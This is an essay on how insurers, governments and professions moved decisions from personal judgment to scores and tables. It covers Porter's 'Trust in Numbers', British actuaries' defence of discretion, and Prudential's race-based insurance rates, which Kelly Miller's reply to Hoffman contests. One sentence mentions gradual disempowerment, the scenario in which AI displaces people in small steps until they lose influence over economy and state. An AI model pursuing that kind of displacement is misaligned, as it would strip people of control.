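# How institutions handed authority to opaque quantitative systems, and what resisted

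## Discretion, opaque numbers and the demand to justify decisions

Since the eighteenth century, insurers, governments, lenders and courts have used tables, ratios and scores to settle questions that officials and professionals once settled case by case. Bank lending is a simple example. One loan officer has known a shopkeeper for ten years, has seen his shop full on Saturdays, and lends because she thinks he will pay. Another has never met the applicant and decides by comparing his score with the bank's cut-off. If the loan goes bad, the first officer has to explain why she trusted the shopkeeper, while the second can point to the score.

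The officer who knows the shopkeeper has discretion, the power of an official or professional to decide a case on their own judgment. Someone with discretion can take account of things that no form covers. The historian Theodore Porter described the long-standing weakness of this arrangement to the developer Adam Florin, in conversations that began in 2017, with the example of a welfare system in which a few people hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Even without any ill will, they may well favour people whose suffering they happen to see nearby, and applicants who strike them as different do especially badly.

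Replacing the acquaintance with a score requires commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of one common unit, such as money or risk. A dam may protect a town, water some orchards and drown a farm; an analyst who expresses all of these in dollars can add and subtract them. Somebody first has to choose the unit and the categories, and that choice has its own effects. The geographer David Livingstone, in *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, recalls the yearly tables of the nineteenth-century French Bureau de Statistique, which showed a few men in their twenties marrying women in their seventies. The men were otherwise unconnected, but once they shared a line in a table, scholars could study them as a group. A measure therefore never removes all discretion, because some of it passes to the people who design the measure.

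The people affected by these systems often cannot see how they work. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three kinds of opacity in credit scores, spam filters and similar systems. First, a company or state may keep the workings secret. Second, the workings may be public, but most people lack the training to understand them. Third, machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data, can produce systems that even their makers do not understand, because of the nature of the algorithms and the scale at which they run. Each kind needs a different remedy, since a borrower may still not understand a lender's formula after a court has ordered the lender to publish it.

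Secrecy and technical difficulty are much older than computers. Porter (1996) points out in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that every American shareholder receives audited accounts and very few can read them. Experts can, but they know that many of the figures do not mean what they appear to mean. Judgment is hardly transparent either, since the officer who has watched the shop for ten years could not write down everything she knows about it. Opacity by itself therefore cannot explain why institutions replaced judgment with numbers. The two officers differ more in what they can offer when somebody demands a reason.

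### When authority passes to a number

Every institution has a justification practice, an accepted way of showing an outsider (a court, a legislature, a regulator, an investor) that a decision was proper. How a number is used in that practice matters more than how sophisticated it is. An audited profit figure only informs investors, who read it alongside whatever else they know and buy or sell as they like. At the other extreme, the number alone determines the decision, and no official weighs the individual case. Rose's *Governing by Numbers* gives the examples of grants that governments distribute to local authorities and health agencies by formula, and of pensions and benefits that rise according to an index.

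Some numbers fall between these, because the decider may depart from them but must explain why. Suppose the bank lets its officer lend to people below the cut-off if she writes a memo giving her reasons, but requires no memo when she refuses them. Authority has passed to the number once people must justify departing from it but not following it. The officer's formal powers have not changed, and the bank can truthfully say that a human being makes every decision. But the memo takes an hour and puts her name on the loan if it fails, while the bank's books don't show which of the people she turned away would have repaid. Departures would probably become rare without anyone forbidding them. "There's certainly power in having the authority to deviate from the rules," Porter told Florin. A score that officers routinely override without having to explain themselves has taken over little authority,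 however official it looks. Such quiet shifts also matter to the argument about gradual disempowerment, which is that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

### Porter's thesis

The best-known account of why institutions accept such a shift is Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Statistical inference took hold first in applied fields such as educational psychology and the testing of medicines, and only later in purer ones, so Porter rejects the usual story that officials and social scientists copied physics out of envy. Porter thinks accountancy is at least as good a model as physics, and quotes a publication manual that told American psychologists to treat the result of a significance test "like an income tax return". Engineers in public agencies likewise practised cost-benefit analysis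 before economists took it up, according to Porter's *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* (2007).

Porter sets truth aside and uses "objective" to mean the opposite of "subjective", so a finding is objective when it does not depend on who made it. He uses "mechanical objectivity" for trust in following explicit rules instead of in a person's judgment. Members of a tightly knit group have little need of it because they know one another's competence and can leave a good deal unsaid. Outsiders lack that knowledge, so they have more reason to trust a figure that anyone could reproduce than an expert's opinion. This is why Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance".

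When an official facing a hostile legislator or a rival agency appeals to her own judgment, her opponents can call it favouritism, and she cannot prove them wrong. If she says that anybody who applied the rule would have reached the same figure, they have to attack the rule or the arithmetic. Taxation is Porter's plainest example. If a state simply asked citizens for a fair share, they would plead hardship. It could appoint wise assessors, whom he calls "accountant-kings", and they might even do better than the rules, but differences between districts would soon appear and people would suspect the assessors of abusing their power. So the tax authority writes rules, tax accountants look for loopholes, and the authority writes more rules.

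On this view, a profession's devotion to rules is a sign of weakness. Porter suggests defining an elite as people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest, and American accountants fall short of that standard. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. They largely lost, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, from dictating everything. In Porter's telling, the US Army Corps of Engineers likewise spelled out its cost-benefit methods because powerful rivals kept challenging them. Such professions gave up judgment in exchange for keeping a place in the decision. The mathematician Philip Davis (1999), in *Why Does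 a Public that Hates Numbers Put Up with So Many Numbers?*, quotes Porter's phrase for this bargain, "self-aggrandizing self-effacement".

Porter's contrasting case is the French state engineers, who planned the country's roads, bridges and canals. Livingstone mentions that they worked on pricing public works and debated how to estimate freight and passenger traffic. They also came under pressure to turn expert judgment into rules that anyone could apply "objectively", but they resisted it. According to Rob Hagendijk's 1999 review of the book and its reception, Porter's explanation is that the engineers formed a professional elite, firmly integrated into a centralised state. No outsider was strong enough to make them follow the results of their calculations. Nineteenth-century British actuaries also kept the freedom to use their own judgment. The Franco-American comparison is valuable because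 the work was similar but the people doing it differed in how secure their positions were. However, France and the United States also differ in many other ways, so comparing only these two countries cannot isolate the cause.

Rules also change who holds power inside an institution. Porter writes that standardised mental tests helped principals assert authority over teachers, and that statistical testing of medicines strengthened federal drug regulators against doctors. Both changes moved discretion away from the people who dealt directly with pupils and patients.

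### Objections to the thesis

*Trust in Numbers* won the Ludwik Fleck Prize in 1997 and had drawn more than forty reviews by the time Hagendijk surveyed them. Many reviewers liked it, he found, "but some despise it". The book invites a suspicion of relativism, since if people trust numbers for social reasons, perhaps accuracy has nothing to do with it. Jerome Ravetz, in *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), expected some readers to dismiss the book as one more attempt to "demystify" quantification, but thought the variety of its historical cases protected it. Porter had also answered in advance, in a passage that Livingstone quotes with approval: "interested human actors make science, but they cannot make it however they choose". That reply seems sufficient, because the thesis concerns the demand for numbers, and a number that an agency adopted out of weakness may still be correct.

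Davis notices that Porter traces quantitative rules to "weakness and vulnerability" but elsewhere counts numbers among the most pervasive forms of power in democracies. Critics on the left say more bluntly that cost-benefit analysis lets economists usurp politics. Porter grants part of this. He replies that economists may work close to the centre of power because others assume they add nothing of their own, and that any proof they acted arbitrarily or creatively counts heavily against them. He calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". The reply is ingenious but incomplete, because Porter also says that accountants' routines conceal many acts of judgment. Where outsiders cannot detect those acts, the presumption is false, and whoever picks the assumptions has more freedom than the word "weakness" suggests.

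According to Ravetz, everybody in environmental risk assessment knows that values and assumptions influence the calculations, and people argue about the numbers in public. He thinks the field is stronger for admitting this, which suggests that numbers do not draw their authority only from seeming impersonal. Ravetz also does not regret the decline of private judgment. He describes British regulation as closed, informal and paternalistic, and blames official complacency for much of the "mad cow" epidemic, during which the government had not even built a database of affected cattle and herds. Livingstone has the opposite worry, that people who mechanise judgment suppress human agency. Porter is closer to the middle than his admirers or critics sometimes suggest. He told Florin that the ideal of rule-bound rigour "enforces a kind of equality", but also that professional discretion can temper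 the rules.

In *Ted's Numbers*, a volume that Wise, Morgan and colleagues put together for Porter's retirement, Fabrice Bardet argues that there are competing families of numbers, backed by competing interests. Accountants traditionally recorded assets at what they had cost, while the international standards that the European Union adopted in 2002 tend to call for "fair value". Both methods are quantitative, so an institution that has replaced judgment with numbers may still have to fight over which numbers to use.

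### Rival explanations

If Porter is right, we would expect institutions to adopt rules after coming under attack from outsiders, exposed institutions to do so before secure ones, and the professionals involved to give way reluctantly. We would expect a different record under other explanations.

The simplest explanation is that numbers predict better. A bank that scores its applicants may just lose less money than a bank that trusts acquaintance. If so, institutions should have tested the number against the people it was about to replace, on known outcomes, and abandoned numbers that failed. Adoption should also have come earlier where outcomes are easy to count, such as deaths and defaults, than where hardly anyone checks them, such as the benefits of a canal decades after its opening. Ravetz gives an example that does not fit. In his view, the calculations supporting the Strategic Defense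 Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, had no foundation in reality. A good predictor can also get worse in use. Porter told Florin that a decent indicator will often perform terribly once an institution rewards people for conforming to it; teachers, for instance, may learn to satisfy an assessment model without seriously educating anyone. A score's accuracy when a bank or a school system adopted it is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy ten years later.

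Numbers also save work when there are many cases. After France expanded its public asylums under a law of 1838, a small number of doctors were treating hundreds or thousands of patients, and a profession that had rested on the relationship between one doctor and one patient had to change. The doctors filled large books with standard columns for occupation, diagnosis, apparent cause and outcome. Porter, who told Florin this history, adds that some of them fought the merging of their figures with those of other asylums. The doctors used these tables to record patients, not to make decisions about them, but the tables show that a large caseload can change professional habits. If saving work is the main reason institutions adopt numbers, adoption should follow caseloads and the price of computing, in secure institutions as readily as in exposed ones, and people should still decide the few large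 cases. Porter's thesis implies the opposite for large cases, where institutions should adopt rules early because big projects attract enemies.

The explanation closest to Porter's, and easy to confuse with it, is that officials use numbers to avoid blame. Davis describes numbers as a refuge from personal responsibility, giving the example of the clerk who only knows what the computer tells him. The entry *Quantification* (2008) in the *International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences* summarises critics who call quantification a way of "making decisions without seeming to decide". Porter's accountants would have preferred to keep their judgment, whereas an official who fears blame is glad to give it up. Such an official would ask for the number before anyone had attacked the office, would seldom override it even when free to, and would cite it when a decision went wrong.

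Finally, numbers let strangers trade. In eighteenth-century Europe farmers sold produce by local weights, and Livingstone notes that a region might defend its own bushel as a symbol of liberty. Trade further afield needed a common measure, and it took state power to impose one. A common measure can favour some parties over others. When late nineteenth-century scientists argued over the standard unit of electrical resistance, Porter told Florin, the British side effectively won, to the advantage of British manufacturers. If trade is the cause, people who want to deal, such as distant buyers and lenders, should be pressing for the number, and its use should spread as the parties grow further apart. American accounting fits rather well, since the regulators who pressed for uniform accounts feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence. But Porter reads the same episode as the defeat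 of a weak profession. To choose between the readings, one has to know whether opponents asked for the number to control a decision or partners asked for it to do business.

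## British life offices and the actuaries who defended judgment

For most of the eighteenth century, British life insurers, which called themselves life offices, did not use the tables available to them. If institutions adopt numbers because numbers predict better, these insurers should have been among the first to do so. When politicians later wanted to make the insurers' calculations uniform, many of the objections came from actuaries, the specialists who did them.

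### How a mortality table prices a policy

A mortality table starts with a group of newborn children and lists how many are still alive at each birthday. An actuary finds the chance of dying at 30 by dividing the number who die between their thirtieth and thirty-first birthdays by the number alive at 30. Two tables dominated British practice in the early nineteenth century. Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, published one for Northampton in 1783, and Joshua Milne, an insurance actuary, published one for Carlisle in 1815.

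| | Northampton | Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at 30 | 4,385 | 5,642 |
| Deaths before 31 | 75 | 57 |
| Chance of dying in the year | 1.71% | 1.01% |
| Cost of a year's cover of £100 | £1.71 | £1.01 |

The last row gives the charge that would exactly cover the claims. An office relying on Price would expect 75 deaths among 4,385 customers aged 30, and so £7,500 of claims, or £1.71 per customer. Customers pay at the start of the year, and the office earns interest until it settles the claims. At 3 per cent, that interest lowers the two charges to £1.66 and £0.98. The Northampton charge is about 70 per cent higher for the same person. The office then adds something for expenses and safety.

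Most families wanted cover for life, and the risk of death rises with age. On the Northampton table, a year's cover costs about £4 at 60. Offices therefore charged the same premium every year, which was more than the risk justified when the customer was young and less when the customer was old. They had to save the early excess to cover the later years. Hendriks, actuary to the Globe, a large London company, pointed out in *On the First Parliamentary Committee on Insurance* that an office selling such policies became a trustee of other people's money for as long as eighty years. He thought the public hardly understood this.

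### Seventy years without tables

The astronomer Edmond Halley published a usable mortality table in 1693. *A 'good, average man'* (McFall, 2011) reports that some seventy years passed before any office used such a table to vary its premiums by age, and that two of the older companies held out for a few decades more. Magazines regularly printed the returns of deaths, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Following the historian Geoffrey Clark, McFall argues that the figures competed with popular beliefs about mortality that were often credible and that some of the mathematicians shared. The available statistics also did not fit London's shifting population very well. Offices managed their risks in other ways, by restricting whom they insured and by spreading their investments.

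The contracts of the time also made a table less necessary, because they did not require insurers to forecast how long anyone would live. The Amicable Society, chartered in 1706, collected the same annual sum from every member and divided a set amount among the families of those who had died that year. If many members died, each family got less, so deaths alone could not bankrupt the society. Hendriks adds that the society did not charge by age until 1807 or promise a fixed sum until 1845. Other insurers covered a life for one year at a time and approved the customer again before renewing.

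The mathematician James Dodson worked out how to calculate level premiums for lifelong cover. The Amicable had refused to admit him because he was over 45, according to The Actuary's *The History of Actuarial Science*. The Equitable, which opened in London in 1762, put his scheme into practice. It promised a fixed sum whenever the member died, in return for a premium that depended on age at entry. Pricing that promise required an estimate of mortality at every later age, so mortality tables became indispensable when the product changed. This suggests that offices were not simply slow to recognise a better predictor.

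The Equitable adopted the Northampton table in the 1780s. If its members died at the Carlisle rates, then for every 1,000 members aged 30, each with £100 of cover, it would collect £1,710 for the year's risk and pay out about £1,010. McFall notes that more accurate statistics later showed that companies like the Equitable had stayed solvent partly by overpricing. Since the policyholders owned the society, they received much of the excess back as bonuses, which increased the sums it would pay at death.

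The same mistake loses money for anyone who sells annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. The British government based its annuity prices on the Northampton table from 1808 until the 1820s, when the official actuary John Finlaison persuaded ministers that they were losing heavily.

Even a rich life assurance society had to decide how much of its money was surplus. *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004), in the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science, traces the profession's public purpose to this problem. The answer depended on claims and premiums many years ahead as well as the cash in hand, so somebody had to choose assumptions about the future and hold back enough money to be safe.

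### Certainty as an advertisement

By the middle of the nineteenth century, life offices were telling customers that their business rested on laws of nature. In an 1876 prospectus, Scottish Amicable offered to predict "with singular exactness" how many people in a large group would die each year. McFall finds that companies used probability in their marketing well before they used it effectively to calculate risk. For much of the period they relied on the Northampton table, which greatly overstated deaths, and they ignored the difference between the population of a town and the people an office had agreed to insure.

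Actuaries had more doubts than the advertisements suggested. Finlaison, who investigated sickness as part of his work for a parliamentary committee of 1825, was left unconvinced that any law of mortality existed. In 1852 the Institute of Actuaries, which practitioners had founded in 1848, called fixed rates of death and sickness "evidently untenable", because every office would have its own rates. *Irritating Accounts of Insurable Lives* finds basic disputes at mid-century over whether general tables helped or harmed pricing and the selection of customers. Making a table also took judgment. Raw death rates fluctuate from one age to the next, so actuaries drew a smooth curve through them by hand, trying not to erase a genuine new trend.

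### What the committee of 1853 asked for

In the late 1830s a few adventurers announced an insurance company with an imaginary capital of £1 million and took more than £200,000 from the public in about four years. Parliament responded in 1844 with an Act that required new companies to register and file a balance sheet every year. In March 1853 the Treasury minister James Wilson told the Commons that the Act had made matters worse, because it encouraged people to trust companies that nobody had really checked.

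In his speech, recorded in Hansard's *Assurance Associations*, Wilson explained why competition would not solve the problem. A customer who distrusts a bank can close the account, but someone who has paid life premiums for twenty years can hardly start again elsewhere. He called the offices "a sacred trust for the future" and complained that not even an actuary could tell a company's condition from its filed balance sheets. By their own figures, twenty-five offices had spent £375,300 on management out of £462,032 in premiums.

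The committee that Wilson obtained wanted the public to be able to compare one office with another, using regular published accounts and, if possible, uniform ways of calculating what each office owed. But the actuaries held that "a sound company depends on judgment and discretion" and that precision was beyond their methods, according to Porter's summary, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024). They warned that uniform rules of calculation imposed by the state might produce "uniform errors". When the committee asked about the accuracy of financial reports, the witness Samuel Ingall answered that the best security was "the character of the parties giving them". William Farr, the leading medical statistician of the day, assured members that "actuaries are gentlemen".

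The actuaries' better argument was that two offices could use the same table and have very different death rates, because one examined applicants carefully and the other accepted almost anybody. A compulsory table would have been too severe for the first office and too lenient for the second. Their appeal to character was much weaker, since Wilson had just described companies whose directors could not be trusted.

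In his review of the committee's report, Hendriks explained how publication could mislead even without fraud. Two offices might each expect to pay £100 in thirty years. An office that assumes its investments will earn 3 per cent must hold about £41 now, while one that assumes 4 per cent needs only about £31 and can declare the other £10 as profit. Hendriks feared that customers would see the larger surplus and "patronize the incautious". He could imagine a law imposing uniform rates in France, which had only five life companies with similar terms, but Britain had about 200, each with its own terms.

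The committee recommended a separate law for insurance, annual statistics, and accounts and valuations every five years. New companies would need at least £10,000 of paid-up capital, invested in government funds. The committee did not propose a compulsory table. *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, published in the Institute of Actuaries' journal, welcomed the recommendations' close match with resolutions the Institute had passed that April.

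The report was also less alarming than Wilson's speech. He had told the Commons that only 59 of the 149 offices founded since 1844 survived. The committee counted 96 survivors out of 140 and found that many of the others had merged. The Spectator's *The Third Period of Assurance* praised Wilson for abandoning his alarm and concluded that customers' caution did more than any statute. It added that no office had yet failed to pay a lawful policy.

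Hendriks thought £10,000 far too little and wanted £50,000 for each branch of business. He noted that New York required the equivalent of at least £25,000. His case was reasonable, but by his own figures the offices founded before 1844 had on average more than £100,000 of paid-up capital, and the newer ones less than £10,000. The Globe had £1 million. His rule would have both protected policyholders and kept out competitors, and these two motives are hard to separate in much of what the older offices proposed.

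### Disclosure without a prescribed method

Parliament passed no comprehensive insurance law for another seventeen years. Meanwhile, weak offices sold themselves to larger ones. The notes to Rawlings (2018), in *A Sacred Trust for the Future*, describe one of the weak offices, the Beacon, which another company acquired and then sold to the Albert. So a policyholder who chose a company carefully could end up depending on a different one.

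The Albert, which had taken over more than twenty offices directly or indirectly, collapsed in August 1869. Policyholders of the European, a similar conglomerate, asked a court to wind it up that year. The judge refused because the company was still paying claims as they fell due, and the law did not then allow a court to close a life office merely because an actuary expected it to run out of money later. The European failed in 1872.

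The Life Assurance Companies Act 1870 dealt with several of these weaknesses. A new office had to deposit £20,000, which it could recover once it had built up a fund of £40,000 from premiums. Mergers needed court approval, and courts now had to count an office's future liabilities when deciding whether it was insolvent. Every office had to file accounts annually and have an actuary investigate its finances every five or ten years. The actuary could still choose the mortality table and rate of interest, but the published summary had to state both.

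An actuary who preferred an unusual table thus had to disclose it but did not have to justify it to an official, so authority stayed with the actuary rather than the figures. The way actuaries justified their choices did change, because rivals and journalists could now examine assumptions that offices had once kept private. When the first returns appeared, The Spectator wrote that an ordinary man choosing an office could at last "exercise an intelligent judgment". That was optimistic, given what Hendriks had explained about interest rates, but a buyer could now at least ask an expert to read the figures.

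Booth (2011), in *'Freedom with Publicity'*, finds that the actuarial profession strongly supported this arrangement, but argues that the arrangement probably made it harder for new companies to enter the market. Only six offices opened in the Act's first thirteen years, whereas Wilson had counted eighteen in a single year. Some of that fall must have been in companies that should never have opened, so the figures alone don't show how much useful competition the deposit prevented.

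### Doctors who would not classify

Doctors had most of the discretion over individual applicants. Before about 1850 most offices either accepted people at the ordinary price or turned them away. Competition from companies that specialised in poorer risks then led them to accept more such applicants at higher premiums, and many offices began asking their medical examiners to place each applicant in one of three or four classes. In 1863 roughly 7 per cent of policyholders were paying extra because of their health.

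The doctors complied reluctantly. "We cannot classify," the medical adviser of the Equity and Law office insisted in 1899, arguing that examiners did their best work by estimating the individual in front of them. George Williamson, an Aberdeen doctor, argued in 1912 that most defects involved so many interwoven influences that classifying them satisfactorily was practically impossible. Actuaries had made a similar argument to Parliament about companies, but they were less sympathetic when doctors made it about customers. The actuary Arthur Bailey complained that young practitioners wrote elaborate reports recommending rejection on trivial grounds. An office made its money by accepting ordinary people, so a doctor who looked for perfect health could lose it a good deal of business.

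Offices did not treat the medical opinion as final either. Borderline applicants could haggle or try another company, and directors sometimes set the premium on what one board called "general business grounds". In 1880 the Norwich Union asked a Liverpool cotton broker for £39 instead of £34 because two of his sisters had died of consumption, and his agent promptly disputed the reasoning. American insurers later replaced much of this bargaining with numerical points.

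The doctors' judgments also shaped the tables. In 1869 twenty offices pooled their records in a new "Healthy Males" table, which covered more than 130,000 men whom medical examiners had passed as fit for the standard premium. Its death rates were a better guide to insured lives than rates based on burials in a provincial town. But they depended partly on how the doctors had selected the men, so an office that dismissed its doctors could not have expected the same results.

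### Whose interests judgment served

The actuaries were right on the central technical question, because no table available in 1853 would have suited every office. The government's own annuities had already shown the danger of a state relying on one wrong table. The actuaries' freedom to choose their methods therefore gave policyholders some protection, provided the actuary was honest and the directors listened.

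The actuaries' other arguments more plainly served their own profession. A decade before Wilson's committee, the actuary Charles Ansell had told Parliament he feared that a government post would go to "some gentlemen of high mathematical talents", fresh from university and with no experience of the business. Experience does matter in setting premiums, but Ansell was also defending a job for people like himself. *Babbage among the insurers* describes the resistance that Thomas Rowe Edmonds and other reforming actuaries met when they wanted the companies' mortality data made public. Keeping the data private did nothing for policyholders and undermined the industry's claim to be scientific. *A Calculating Profession* (Alborn 1994) traces how actuaries sought an alliance with men of science in the 1820s and later kept their distance from some scientific values.

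So the actuaries protected both the public and themselves. The law of 1870 kept the more defensible half of their position by letting them choose a method but requiring them to disclose it. It also obliged every office to pay for their work. Their success fits Porter's account only loosely. They had gentlemanly standing, but they were a young profession in an industry full of scandal, where his thesis would lead one to expect strict rules. The variety of the offices and the quarrels between old and new companies probably helped them as much as their status did.

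The Equitable later tested how far such discretion could go. Between 1957 and 1988 it sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into a yearly income. When market rates fell below the guarantee in the 1990s, the directors adopted a policy of cutting final bonuses so that the guaranteed rate produced no more income than the market rate. For example, a saver with £100,000 and a guaranteed rate of 10 per cent should receive £10,000 a year. If the market rate was 8 per cent, the society could cut the saver's final bonus so that only £80,000 remained, and the guarantee would then produce £8,000, the same as £100,000 at the market rate. The directors argued that the policy was fair to members without guarantees, and that the society's articles gave them absolute discretion over bonuses.

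The society brought a test case against Alan Hyman, who represented policyholders with guarantees. It won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal, and in July 2000 the House of Lords unanimously dismissed its appeal in *Equitable Life Assurance Society v Hyman*. Lord Steyn held that the articles contained an implied term preventing the directors from using their discretion to defeat the guarantees. The directors could still decide the size of bonuses, but they could not pay a member a smaller one for exercising a guarantee.

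The Equitable put the cost at about £1.5 billion. Unlike its cautious predecessors, it had distributed most of its surplus and held no large reserve against such a loss. After failing to find a buyer, it closed to new business in December 2000. Merrick, writing as the financial services ombudsman in *Inspiring public trust*, said that actuaries had been key advisers in this and two other insurance scandals, and that the public had the impression of "incompetence or worse".

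## Medical points, race and sex in American life insurance

British medical examiners insisted that they could not sort applicants into classes, but two Americans at the insurer New York Life, the doctor Oscar Rogers and the actuary Arthur Hunter, thought simple addition would do it. On 23 October 1919, they presented "The Numerical Method of Determining the Value of Risks for Insurance" to a joint meeting of insurance doctors and actuaries. E+S Rück's *Credit Programs*, a newsletter for insurers, dates the birth of underwriting, the work of deciding whom to insure and at what price, to that day. People had already been doing this work for two centuries, but the numerical method changed who could do it.

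### One applicant in points

Every applicant starts at 100, which stands for the deaths a mortality table predicts at that person's age. The underwriter adds points, called debits, for unfavourable facts and subtracts credits for favourable ones. Each point is worth one per cent of the expected deaths, so people with a total of 150 are expected to die at one and a half times the standard rate.

The example below is a man who is 5 feet 10 inches tall, weighs 255 pounds, and has a fast pulse and a long-lived family. The points are modern values, not those of 1919, and come from IMMS's textbook chapter *Factors Affecting Risk*.

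| | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting figure | 100 |
| Height and weight | +25 |
| Pulse persistently between 90 and 100 | +50 |
| Very good family history | −15 |
| Total | 160 |

If standard men of his age die at a rate of 5 per 1,000 a year, the insurer should expect 8 deaths among 1,000 men with his total of 160. *Debits, Credits and Flats* (Fulks, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that one extra death per 1,000 lives adds about $1 to the price of every $1,000 of cover. His cover for the year therefore costs $8 per $1,000 instead of $5, before expenses. Insurers usually round such totals into price classes, so he might pay the 150 per cent rate of $7.50. Because the points are percentages, they cost more as people age. Where the standard rate is 20 deaths per 1,000, a total of 160 means 12 extra deaths per 1,000 instead of 3.

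Before insurers used points, a company's chief medical officer and its actuary read the reports on each applicant and formed an opinion. *Numerical System of Rating* (2014) concedes that spinning a coin might have been about as fair for some impaired applicants. Rogers and Hunter rejected the argument that medical directors could rely on experience when a condition was too rare for statistics. In a passage Kita quotes in *The Rating of Substandard Lives*, they wrote that a person without data on a special hazard "is equally unable to express an expert judgment anyhow".

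Doctors still had to decide whether a heart murmur was harmless or a sign of damage, and to take the pulse. By the textbook's figures, a pulse persistently above 100 adds nearly 200 debits instead of 50, which would raise this man's total to about 310. But once the doctors had recorded their findings, a clerk could price the policy. A medical director who believed the man was healthier than his total indicated would have had to say which entry was wrong, while accepting the total required no argument.

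The people who set the points now made the larger judgments. According to IMMS, some early ideas of a healthy build came from ancient Greek statues. Insurers replaced them with the findings of a study, published in 1913, of policies sold between 1885 and 1908. Even so, until 1979 underwriters assumed that an enlarged heart raised mortality by 50 to 100 per cent, even with no other sign of disease. A study covering about 4.35 million policies then showed that the rule was wrong. British actuaries had warned Parliament about such "uniform errors". Adding points together is also accurate only if risks neither overlap nor make each other worse. E+S Rück points out that modern statistical models correct for overlap to avoid counting the same danger twice.

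Porter's thesis does not explain this episode well. The proposal came from two senior employees of a large company addressing their own professions, not from a hostile legislature. Insurance Hall of Fame's *Arthur Hunter* credits the method with making it practical to insure people with higher than normal mortality, which suggests a commercial motive. Better prediction and cheaper processing seem enough to explain the episode.

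### Prudential's second price list

American insurers were already classifying customers much more crudely. In 1875 Prudential began selling industrial insurance, small policies for working people, with premiums of a few cents that an agent collected at the door every week. It charged Black and white customers the same. Wiggins (2013), in *Managing Risk, Managing Race*, attributes this more to inattention than to principle, because the company had never considered that Black people might buy its policies.

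Many Black Americans bought policies, and in 1881 Prudential surveyed its deaths by race. It found that Black policyholders, most of whom had recently lived in slavery, were dying at a rate about 50 per cent higher than white ones. From 28 March it cut benefits for new Black adult customers by one-third and raised the weekly premium for Black infants from three cents to five. The adult cut almost exactly offset the difference in deaths. At $100 per death, 10 deaths among 1,000 white customers would cost the company $1,000, as would 15 deaths among 1,000 Black customers at $66.67 each. Metropolitan Life, a rival that had stopped insuring Black people, resumed later that year with the same cut.

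This was actuarial classification, which treats a person according to the average outcome of their assigned group. The points system did the same with weight and pulse. But Prudential's rule gave every Black adult the same reduction, including those whom a medical examiner would have found in perfect health.

### The campaign for equal rates

In 1884 Julius Chappelle, the only Black member of the Massachusetts House of Representatives, introduced a bill against racial discrimination in life insurance. Katzenstein (2019), in *A Simple Act of Justice*, follows the campaign that he and other Black politicians, journalists and lawyers waged across the northern states. An officer of the American insurer Equitable Life had invited one of them, the New York lawyer T. McCants Stewart, to buy a policy without knowing that Stewart was Black. When they met, the embarrassed officer said that he could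 not offer him a white man's rates, and Stewart ended the conversation.

A Massachusetts law of 1884 forbade life insurers to charge Black customers more than white customers or to pay them less. A company that refused a Black applicant had to provide, on request, a certificate from its examining doctor stating that the reason was health and not colour. Connecticut, Rhode Island, Ohio, New York, Michigan and Minnesota had passed similar laws by 1895. Katzenstein also lists a New Jersey law of 1894, but *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) dates it to 1902.

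John Tarbox, the Massachusetts insurance commissioner, objected in 1887 that the law "forbids a proper distinction". He would have supported equal prices if Black and white people lived equally long on average. But they did not, and a company's safety depended on estimating lifespans correctly. On this view, Prudential was not discriminating, because it charged Black customers more for risk and not out of dislike.

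The campaigners did not reject pricing by risk. The Massachusetts law compared Black customers with white people "of the same age, sex, general condition of health and prospect of longevity", so it left those other classifications in place. Katzenstein thinks this narrowed racial justice to equal treatment for people with equal risks and excluded the question of what was owed to those whose lives slavery and poverty had shortened. That fairly describes the law's limits, but a Black worker in Boston who wanted a decent burial had good reason to take the equal rate first.

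### Hoffman's figures and Miller's reply

Prudential responded to the laws with a book by Frederick Hoffman, a young German immigrant who wrote well about statistics. The company hired him in 1894, and two years later the American Economic Association published his *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. According to Wiggins, earlier writers on race had measured skulls and brains, whereas Hoffman gathered official figures on whole populations, which made his work look far more reliable. He argued that Black Americans were dying out because of "race and heredity" rather than how they lived.

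Kelly Miller, a Black mathematician at Howard University, examined the numbers the following year. Hoffman relied on the census of 1890, which showed the Black population's ten-year growth falling from 22 per cent to 13.5 per cent. Miller argued in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* that a drop that large after decades of gradual change more likely showed that the census had missed people, especially in the South. He then accepted the census for the sake of argument. The white population had grown by 11.6 million, but immigration accounted for 5.8 million of that. Without the immigrants, it had grown by 13.35 per cent, slightly less than the Black population, so if the census figures meant that Black Americans were heading for extinction, they meant the same for white Americans.

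The death rates were harder to dismiss. In ten large cities, Hoffman found 32.6 deaths a year per 1,000 Black residents and 20.1 per 1,000 white residents. Miller replied that Hoffman had never compared Black people with white people who were equally poor. Hoffman's own evidence included a statement that half of the Black children who died had never seen a doctor. The rate for Black residents of Washington, 32.6, was lower than the rate for the whole city of Munich, 33.4, and Miller asked what racial defect explained the deaths in Hoffman's native Germany. In the District of Columbia, the Black death rate had fallen from 40.8 to 29.5 in twenty years, and an inborn weakness could hardly have changed so quickly.

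Miller's reply refutes the prediction of extinction and seriously weakens the explanation by heredity. It does not show that Prudential had miscounted its claims, and an insurer can set a profitable price without knowing why its customers die. Hoffman kept using the figures to defend unequal rates. *Race and Mortality* (1902) reports his opinion that it would be "the height of folly" to offer equal rates. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Book Review* of Wiggins's later book on the subject says that Hoffman failed to examine his prior beliefs, and that he used the data neither to understand the disparity nor to refine Prudential's rates.

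### How insurers got round the laws

State laws against charging different prices by race could not make insurers seek Black customers. Insurers in Massachusetts protested, then told their agents to stop soliciting Black customers. As more states passed such laws, Prudential stopped soliciting Black customers everywhere. It still accepted Black applicants who came on their own, at the standard price, and Hoffman reported in 1900 that there were few of them.

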